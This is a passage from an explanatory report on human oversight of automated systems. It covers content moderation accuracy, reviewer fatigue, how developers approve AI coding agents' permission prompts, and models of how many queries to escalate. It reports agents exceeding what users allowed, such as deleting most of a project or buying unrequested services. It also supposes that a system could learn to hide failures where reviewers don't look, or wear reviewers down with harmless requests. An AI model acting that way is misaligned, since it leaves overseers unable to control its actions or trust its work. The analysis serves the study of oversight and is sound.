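More recent figures come from the moderation reports that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish regularly. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems, so the best-known accuracy figures describe software rather than people. TikTok reported that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content in the second half of 2025 and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

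The 97.6% is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't include violations that the software missed. A system that removed only the most blatant posts could score 99% and still leave most of the harmful material online. The figure also isn't necessarily a decline from the 99.1% accuracy that Euronews (2024) reported for TikTok's automated moderation, because the older figure covered videos and advertisements, while the newer report also includes comments.

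Appeals provide another check on both human and automated decisions. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the DSA. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases about content that a platform has left up as well as content and accounts it has removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms, such bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

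Neither percentage is a general error rate, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform got it wrong. If 30 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and users appeal two-thirds of the wrong decisions but only 5% of the correct ones, there will be 20 justified appeals and about 48 unjustified ones. The platform would then reverse 29% of the appealed decisions even though only 3% of all its decisions were wrong. One advantage of the independent bodies over every other check here is that the platform doesn't review its own decisions.

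### When AI takes the easy cases

Platforms have handed much of this work to AI. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. According to Social Media Today, it had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024 but up 64 from the previous report. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described the company's continuing move to "AI-first" moderation and the dismissed workers' campaign against it.

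Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Axios that AI already did half of its content review, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That title applies the 90% to staff, but the Financial Times reported that Meta planned for language models to handle over 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

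Meta (2026) says that people will keep the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. AI will take repetitive reviews of graphic content, but also areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics, so the division isn't purely between easy and hard. Still, the people who remain should expect a more difficult mix. The following made-up numbers show what that does to them:

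| | Easy posts | Hard posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time needed for each | 20 s | 120 s | 30 s on average |
| Human accuracy | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| Total time | 5 h | 3 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |

If AI takes all 900 easy posts, human accuracy falls from 96% to 80% because only the harder posts remain. The drop is not a sign of fatigue, since no moderator has become worse at the job.

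The number of posts to review has fallen by 90%, but the work has fallen by only 60%, because the hard posts that remain accounted for 40% of it. A company that also cut its reviewers by 90% would leave them 30 seconds for each hard post, a quarter of the time needed. The average before the change was also 30 seconds, so a manager who looked only at average handling time would miss the problem.

It is unclear whether this has happened at TikTok or Meta, because the published headcounts don't include how long the remaining moderators get for each decision. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that some departments were down to "skeleton teams" and that AI systems often misjudged context in languages other than English. These complaints came from anonymous staff whose colleagues were losing their jobs.

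Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations. If reviewers make 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions, the systems would make 8.7. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the figures come from internal tests and have not been independently verified. The accounts it consulted do not specify what counted as an error or which languages were included. In March, Meta had claimed that mistakes about adult sexual solicitation fell by more than 60%. If both figures are right and the tests are comparable, the improvement for other kinds of content must be much smaller.

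Human answers still matter when an AI system is accurate. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, which would include any made in a hurry.

### Standards that move with the mix

A change in the mix of cases can also alter what people count as a violation. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while the other students' answers stayed the same. Prevalence-induced concept change is this widening of a category when clear examples of it become scarce.

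In further experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue.

Two other experiments are closer to moderation. In one, people judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, they began to judge more of the other faces as threatening. In the other experiment, people played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

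A moderator might drift in the same way. If AI removes the crude slurs before the moderator sees them, a sarcastic remark may start to look like hate speech. If AI removes the harmless posts instead, violations become more common in the queue, and the moderator may grow more lenient. If AI removes both, mostly borderline cases remain, and the experiments provide little evidence of how the moderator's judgment would shift.

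This drift is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect in security work, where people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast searching a cluttered picture for a target with sorting single items into categories. Moderators do both. When violations are rare, a moderator may be more likely to miss a violent scene while searching a ten-minute video, but may also judge single comments more harshly.

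Moderators also have detailed written rules, which the students with the dots didn't, and auditors who correct their mistakes. The rules should slow the drift, but the auditors may not, because they draw their samples from the same changing mix and their standards could shift along with the moderators'. If that happened, audit scores would stay high while decisions slowly changed.

### Annotators who stay accurate for months

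People who do repetitive work on a screen don't always get worse at it. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The researchers expected to find clear signs of fatigue. They followed everyone who completed at least 100 tasks of a given type, over nine months for picture descriptions and three months for the others:

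| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about a picture | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checking task is the most like moderation. Workers voted on 50 question-and-answer pairs in about three minutes, one every 3.6 seconds, and were slightly more accurate at the end than at the beginning. They also got faster with experience while their accuracy held steady. The trade-off between speed and accuracy applies at a given level of skill, and practice can improve both.

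Accuracy here means agreement with a majority of other workers, which could hide a drift that everyone shared. The researchers tested for this by sending 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time. This is a stronger check than an audit by colleagues who see the same queue. Accuracy was a little less stable for the picture descriptions, where errors rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4%.

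Hata and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,134 workers to different standards for accepting their work. Workers didn't try harder when the standard was higher. Those who met it carried on as before, and many who fell short left. If moderators respond the same way, a 98% target would work mainly by removing people and do little to improve the accuracy of those who stay.

These workers had much more freedom than a moderator. They could stop whenever they were tired, and they had an hour for a three-minute checking task. An average over months would also miss a decline that began every afternoon and was gone by morning, such as the drop within a session that Mou and colleagues found in nine online workers. The study is good evidence that months of repetition needn't make people less accurate, but it can't show how they would have done with half the time, because they set their own pace.

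## How well people review the actions of AI agents

The online annotators who stayed accurate for months had only the annotation to think about. A developer using a coding agent is trying to fix a bug or finish a feature, and the agent's requests interrupt that work. A wrong answer from the developer can also do damage within seconds, because the agent acts on it immediately.

### What a click allows

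Zhong and colleagues reproduce a permission request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wanted to replace one word in one file. Codex wrote a short script that checks whether the file exists, swaps the word and searches the file for the result. It displayed the whole script and asked for permission to run it. The user could simply approve the script, or approve it and tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, the command that edits files in place.

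A simple yes lets the command run once, with the user's own access to the computer. As with the poisoned build described earlier, the prompt may not show what the command will do. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line.

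Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a standing permission. Codex applies it to later commands that begin the same way, so a user who wanted one word changed may also have approved later edits to other files.

How often a developer has to answer depends on the product. Zhong and colleagues compiled the default rules of six agents for their built-in file tools (commands that the agent runs in a shell go through separate filters):

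| Agent | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses |

Many users then loosen the defaults. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits much the same things. It's unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost anything, or only of users with rules, which would mean about half did.

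Anthropic also found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Standing permissions reduce the number of queries, but they also limit what even an attentive reviewer can catch. Suppose a user stops half of the dangerous commands they see, and their standing rules let 40% of dangerous commands run without a prompt. The user then stops only 30% of all dangerous commands.

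### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment appears to be the largest direct test of how well people review an agent's requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

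Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is

13.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) ≈ 13.6% ± 2.1 percentage points,

or about 11.5% to 15.7%. (An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.) The interval covers only the luck of which testers took part. It doesn't cover any difference between these testers and developers at work.

The catch rate also fell as sessions went on, as one would expect from alert fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

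Even early in a session, though, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If the early catch rate of 17% had held throughout, testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Fatigue that builds up within a session can therefore explain only roughly 36 of the 910 misses, although some testers may have arrived with habits from months of using such agents.

This may be partly because the testers had little to lose. Deleting a stranger's practice project isn't frightening, and testers may assume that whoever set up the study made it safe. Developers might look harder at a command that threatens their own work. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated, and developers often have deadlines that the testers didn't. It's hard to say whether these differences raise or lower the figure overall.

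Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it published the study to justify making its automated check the default. That isn't a reason to dismiss the study, and the company describes the basic set-up clearly. But it chose the commands, decided what counted as "clearly dangerous", and published a summary without the data. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment.

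### Fatigue or selection?

A fall from 17% to 5% is too large to be chance unless very few testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many did. If 100 did, the 95% interval for the 5% figure would be about 2% to 11%, still well below the early rate of 17%.

A bigger problem is that the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful, on average, from the start. Someone who approves everything in a second gets through more prompts than someone who reads each command. Rejecting a command can also stop the agent or change what it does next, so people who never reject may see more requests. The catch rate would then be lower in this group even if nobody had become less careful.

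A simple model helps to judge how much of the drop in the catch rate selection could explain. Suppose there are only two kinds of tester and neither ever tires. Careful testers stop 40% of dangerous commands, and fast clickers stop none. An early catch rate of 17% then means that 42.5% of testers are careful, and a late rate of 5% means that 12.5% are. For selection alone to explain the drop, the careful share would have to fall by about 70%, or by more if fast clickers sometimes stop a command.

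That is a steep fall, so selection probably doesn't explain everything, but it could explain a lot. If the careful share only halved, selection alone would lower the catch rate to 8.5%, leaving 3.5 of the 12 percentage points for fatigue to explain.

A better design would randomly assign the position of the dangerous command before the session starts. One third of the testers might see it at the 5th prompt, one third at the 30th and one third at the 60th, and everyone would have to complete at least 60 prompts. The three groups would then have the same mix of careful and careless people, so any difference between them would come from the number of prompts or the time spent. Researchers would also have to count early dropouts as part of their assigned groups, or the groups would no longer be comparable. About 105 testers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%,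 so a study of 1,053 people is large enough. Anthropic's study may have randomised the position, but the company doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the command, and testers who never reached 50 prompts could not have seen it after that point.

Two additions to the experiment would show what kind of decline this is. Giving half of each group a break before the dangerous command would test whether rest restores the catch rate. Planting unusual but harmless commands would measure false alarms, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose testers rejected 3% of harmless prompts at the start, so that *d′* was about 0.9. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, *d′* would have fallen to about 0.2, a loss of sensitivity. If they rejected only 0.5%, *d′* would be unchanged and they would only have adopted a stricter criterion for rejecting prompts, which is a fairly reasonable response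 to 50 harmless ones in a row.

### People who catch more

The closest independent experiment produced much better results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and banking. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

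Even this figure may be too low, because 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many people would welcome it. Excluding that action, they blocked 68%.

Yan's participants saw each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands. Yan's participants also had good reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and they made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each. Any of these differences could explain why they did better, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It can't measure fatigue either, because 18 prompts are too few and the unwanted actions were spread across the day. It does show that people don't approve everything just because an AI system proposes it.

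Yan also tested standing permissions. Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They received fewer prompts than participants who were asked about every action, about 11 on average, but the standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour (95% interval 8 to 32 points).

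Participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Only 15 ran automatically, so careless "allow" rules explain few of them. Some of the approved actions were ones that participants had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take. They were prompted about 56 such actions and approved 24. It's unclear why. The assistant's account of the situation may have changed their minds, or perhaps people who have set rules feel that the rules are already protecting them. Participants reported high control in every version of the system, so their sense of control did not indicate how many unwanted actions they stopped.

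Confidence was just as uninformative in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who oversaw agents. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal. They ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but they sometimes misread the evidence they had, and they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect (an error that causes no visible failure). A record of a reviewer's activity is therefore weak evidence that the review was good.

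### Approval in everyday work

Approval rates in real use are even higher than the tester study suggests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the company may have calculated the two figures differently.

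Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, a far higher rate than for individual commands. Anthropic offers this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. The comparison shows that users are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most single commands give them nothing to disagree with, so a careful user might well reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

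*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 respondents who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overstate how careful they are. The answers also aren't very consistent, since 70% of respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions.

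The same practitioners scrutinized some requests more than others, much like the nurses who responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. Of those surveyed, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never let an agent act as a system administrator.

Their rules of thumb don't always protect them. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which they regard as low-risk, but an attacker needs only read access to steal a password or an SSH key. Most respondents also said they would never share sensitive data, but developers can apply that rule only if the prompt shows which files the command will read.

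Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers about both the code their agents write and the actions the agents take. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. They may think of the code as the product and the commands as steps towards it. But a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code wouldn't reveal the damage.

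Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is probably because heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more prompts to get through, rather than because the knowledge made them careless.

### When review is part of the accident

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files in real use between February 2024 and March 2026, from sources such as bug trackers, social media and a government database of security flaws. The user's review contributed to 105 of the reported accidents, the model itself to 168, and the surrounding software to 218, with some accidents having more than one cause.

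In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command, so at least six reports involve both problems.

Zhong and colleagues connect automatic approval with fatigue, since the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but a user who turns the prompts off on the first day has not had time to tire of them. Turning the prompts off also means there are no more answers whose quality could decline. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

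The 290 reports can't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and people seldom report a disaster that a prompt prevented. They are better evidence of how it fails. Some also describe weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as serious as damage to a live system. Flagged sessions are far from typical, so 6.3% is not a general accident rate, but the result shows that people approve harmful actions in their own projects too.

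### Judging a ready-made proposal

Fatigue can't fully explain why so many testers approved a dangerous command early in a session. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect the first decision.

Developers have to think about what a command should do when they write it, but when they review one, they only have to decide whether it looks acceptable, and a fluent, relevant proposal usually does. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own view. They also describe experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, but they fail when the plan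 is misleading or the tests don't cover the fault.

People who review an agent's actions may also lose the knowledge they need to do it well. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of one of them, operators lose more of their skills and their awareness of the situation as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when their intervention matters most.

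Suppose a developer used to type database commands by hand and now only approves the ones an agent writes. After a year, they may forget which command deletes a table and which only empties it. The agent needs their help only with rare and difficult cases, which they have had the least chance to practise.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues build on this irony to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires expertise, critical judgement and up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing. People who delegate their work to agents exercise these abilities less. They also pay less attention when the agent rarely needs correcting, so they understand less of what is happening when it does. More capable agents make both problems worse.

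Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review harder still. A system that could predict what its reviewer won't inspect might even learn to leave its failures there. They don't show that this loop has occurred in a deployed agent.

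The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Research on automation gives good reason to expect people to lose skills they don't use, but much of the newer evidence concerns people who let AI do a task for them, such as writing an essay, rather than approve an agent's actions. One of the cited studies found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote with a language model. As with the brain scans of people who saw repeated security warnings, reduced activity may reflect less effort without any lasting loss of ability.

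The argument also covers both fatigue and loss of skill, which develop at very different speeds. A developer doesn't forget how shell commands work in the course of 50 prompts, so loss of skill can't explain a decline within one session. Sleep might cure the fatigue, but it wouldn't restore a skill that has faded over a year. Studies that follow reviewers for an afternoon can therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim about long-term loss of skill.

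Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions in a plan that unfolds as the user watches. They also doubt people can adapt fast enough to keep up with more capable agents. Their first reply gives a reason adaptation would be harder, but it doesn't show that people are failing to adapt.

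### From approving to monitoring

Data suggest that experienced users may be adapting somewhat. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

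Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a developer who stops answering prompts may still be supervising, and the fall in careful approvals is partly a move to a better method.

The practitioners' survey gives this interpretation some support. Of the respondents, 69% said they step in while the agent is working, and half set limits before it starts. Most were also more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage.

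But a higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one between early and late prompts, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it and may have trusted it more from the beginning.

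Monitoring also has limits. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who watches an agent for that long in case something goes wrong has much the same job as Mackworth's radar observers, who began to miss more signals within half an hour. Few developers are likely to watch at all, and 40% of the surveyed practitioners said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

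A more serious problem is that monitoring works only if the user can stop or undo the damage. In the accident reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. But 40% of the harm was permanent in the reports that showed whether recovery was possible. Letting the agent work and checking afterwards is probably better than approving every line when the project has a full version history, but even noticing immediately is too late for a leaked key or a wiped drive.

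Researchers could test the two interpretations by planting dangerous-looking actions in experienced users' sessions with automatic approval. If these users have become better monitors, they should stop most of the actions before any harm would be done. If they have stopped looking, they should do no better than the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts.

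## How many questions an AI system should put to a tiring reviewer

An agent that rarely asks leaves most of its actions unchecked, but constant questions may wear out the reviewer. If answers get worse as queries accumulate, there may be a point beyond which more questions lead the reviewer to stop fewer dangerous actions. That point depends on how quickly people tire and how well the software picks out the actions worth asking about.

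### The daily load

The number of queries a reviewer gets in a day is

queries = actions × escalation rate.

Suppose a developer's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and queries the developer on 10% of them, or 100 times. The developer then switches to a newer version that queries on only 5% of its actions, and runs eight agents at once. Each agent asks half as often, but the developer now gets 8,000 × 5% = 400 queries a day, four times as many as before. With eight times as many actions, the query rate would have to fall to an eighth of the original 10%, or 1.25%, to keep the load at 100.

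Even at little more than a minute each, 400 queries would fill the developer's working day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this kind of saturated oversight among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

An agent can escalate less often as it learns from earlier answers. If its user has approved the same test command fifty times, it could reasonably stop asking about it, and many users arrange this themselves with standing permissions. The escalation rate rises again when the agent meets new situations, such as moving from editing code to managing servers, where its user's earlier answers cover few of the actions it takes. It also rises when people become more cautious, for instance when a company has an accident and makes its agents ask about anything remotely similar. More capable agents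 also get more varied work, so the rate may not keep falling.

### Learning to ask less

In some simple settings, the total number of questions has a strict upper limit. The KWIK learner described in the first section asks only when its remaining hypotheses disagree. Each answer therefore eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 1,000 can ask at most 999 questions. Li, Littman and Walsh designed the KWIK framework, in *Knows What It Knows*, for systems whose own exploration affects which examples they learn from.

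The limit can be much lower when the hypotheses have a simple structure. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of 20 measurements, the learner doesn't know the weights, and the human always answers exactly. The learner can then work out any case that is a linear combination of earlier ones, so it needs at most 20 questions, even if it faces a million cases. Its escalation rate approaches zero as the number of cases grows.

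However, the limit applies to one fixed problem, so a new tool or kind of task can restart the count. It also doesn't spread the questions out, so a learner could ask all 999 on its first day.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets a similar goal for an agent that must avoid disaster while it is still learning. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it aims to become nearly as safe as the mentor while the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, it might ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, which would lower the overall rate from 1% of steps to 0.1%.

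In that example, total questions grow with the square root of the number of steps, so running the agent eight times as fast would still multiply the questions in a given period by √8, or about 2.8. The mentor in this model also has a fixed policy and never tires, so the number of questions that arrive on the same afternoon doesn't affect the mentor's answers.

Researchers worried about how much human labour oversight requires before they worried about fatigue. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person oversee a program for four hours as it learned to play Atari video games. The person blocked catastrophic moves, and a second program learned to imitate the person's decisions, then took over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them. But Saunders and colleagues calculated that harder environments would require an infeasible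 amount of human labour.

One reason review can take so many hours is that catastrophic moves are rare. If the program that imitates the reviewer needs 1,000 examples of catastrophic moves, and only one move in 10,000 is catastrophic, the reviewer has to watch 10 million moves. At one per second, that takes about 2,800 hours.

Later robotics methods try to request human help more selectively, for example only when a situation is new or risky. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), such methods still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's system gives these jobs to a second learned program and keeps the human as a safety backstop. This should reduce the operator's work considerably, but an operator who rarely has to act can become less attentive, like a radar observer watching an empty screen.

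### The best number of questions

To find the best number of queries, suppose that a guard, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, gives every action a risk score. It sends the *n* riskiest actions of the day to a reviewer and lets the rest run. Let *q*(*n*) be the number of dangerous actions among those *n*, and let *r*(*n*) be the reviewer's average reliability over *n* reviews. If the queries arrive in random order, a dangerous action is equally likely to come up at any point in the day, so the expected number of catches is

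*C*(*n*) = *q*(*n*) × *r*(*n*).

One more query may bring another dangerous action to the reviewer's attention, but it also makes the reviewer slightly less reliable on average. If both quantities change smoothly, catches peak where

*q*′(*n*) / *q*(*n*) = −*r*′(*n*) / *r*(*n*),

which means that the proportional gain in *q* equals the proportional loss in *r*. Before that point, extra queries increase the number of catches. After it, they reduce it.

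Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes a simple curve for a tiring reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, reliability on the *k*-th review is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *k* − 25)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, right half of the time by the 50th, and right only 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. Now suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 actions are dangerous and that the guard ranks actions fairly well, with 6 of the 10 among the top 25:

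| Queries | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.87 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 |

The best of these four escalation rates is 5%, or 50 of the 1,000 actions. Going from 25 to 50 queries is worthwhile because *q* rises by a third while *r* falls by only 13%. Going from 50 to 100 raises *q* by an eighth but lowers *r* by more than a third. If the guard sends all 1,000 actions, the reviewer sees every dangerous one but stops fewer than half as many as with 25 queries.

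Real reviewers miss dangerous commands even when fresh. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about 17% of them early in a session. If the reviewer in the table were 17% as reliable throughout, all the expected catches would shrink by the same factor, so 50 queries would still be best, but the reviewer would stop only about 1.2 of the 10 dangerous actions. Choosing the right number of queries therefore helps little when the reviewer can't recognise a dangerous command.

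It also can't make up for a large increase in volume. With eight times as many actions and an equally good guard, there would be 80 dangerous actions, with 48 in the top 200, 64 in the top 400 and 72 in the top 800. One reviewer would catch about 18.1, 18.5 and 17.6 of them respectively. At best, that is 23% of the dangerous actions, compared with 70% before the increase. Eight reviewers with 50 queries each would bring the share back to 70%.

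A high volume of queries can also be exploited, because a reviewer worn down by harmless requests is more likely to approve a harmful one.

### When asking more does no harm

The peak at 50 queries depends heavily on the assumptions. Here are the expected catches for the same guard and the same 10 dangerous actions when one assumption changes at a time:

| Queries | Original assumptions | Reliability falls by 0.005 per review | Reliability never falls below 0.8 | Riskiest actions reviewed first |
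|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

If people tire a quarter as fast, 100 queries are as good as 50. If they tire quickly but even an exhausted reviewer is right 80% of the time, asking about everything catches the most problems. The case against asking more therefore holds only if tired reviewers become so unreliable that they are close to rubber-stamping.

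The order of the queries matters just as much. If the reviewer sees the riskiest actions first, additional queries come at the end of the day and can't affect the earlier answers. The reviewer catches few more problems by answering them, but loses only the time they take. A moderation platform or a security centre with a backlog can sort its queries by risk, but a coding agent usually can't, because it has to finish one step before it knows the next.

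The best number of queries also depends on how good the guard is. If its risk scores were worthless, every query would be equally likely to involve a dangerous action, and the reviewer would still have at least a 20% chance of catching the action when there was one. The reviewer would catch about 0.4 dangerous actions with 50 queries and 2.4 with 1,000, so asking about everything would be best, although the result would still be poor. Asking less is better when the guard is good enough that the actions it lets through are mostly safe.

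In this model, a reviewer can handle up to 25 queries a day, and adding queries within that limit does no harm. The model doesn't include breaks, so someone who recovers over lunch could handle more.

All of this assumes that tired people approve too much. The radiologists described in the first section made the opposite mistake in the late morning, calling back more healthy women. A reviewer who tired in that way might still stop an agent's dangerous actions, but too many queries would lead the reviewer to block harmless ones as well.

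The evidence from real people doesn't settle which column is most accurate. Anthropic's testers stopped a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which would fit the first column, but part of that drop may be due to differences between the testers who got that far and those who didn't. The Swedish advice-line nurses showed no large change in their ratings after about 26 calls, and the online annotators remained accurate for months. Neither group was approving an agent's commands, and nobody has yet measured a full reliability curve for people who do.

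### A simulation with 125 actions

Turan tested the idea on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Many were deliberately difficult, including disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder that the developer can easily download again. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard then asked about every action above a chosen score.

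Turan first calculated which policy would have the lowest penalty without any fatigue. The penalty was 50 points for letting a forbidden action run, 5 for letting an action run that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe action. The best policy was to ask about almost everything, because the guard couldn't catch every dangerous action without also asking about nearly all the safe ones.

The tiring reviewer changed this result. For three assumed capacities, the simulation produced these figures:

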